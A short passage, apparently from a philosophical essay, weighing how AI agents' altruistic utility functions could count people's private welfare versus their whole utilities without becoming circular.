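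The version with private welfare also leaves out some suffering. If Clara is ill and Ben is distressed about it, an agent that counts only private welfare would relieve her illness but give no weight to his distress. Counting such distress for everyone, including the AI agents, would make the utilities circular again. A developer could compromise by having the agents count people's whole utilities, including their grief for one another, but give no weight to other AI agents' utilities. The strength of the agents' care for people would then have no upper limit, unless people came to care about the agents' utilities in return, as the fond user did.
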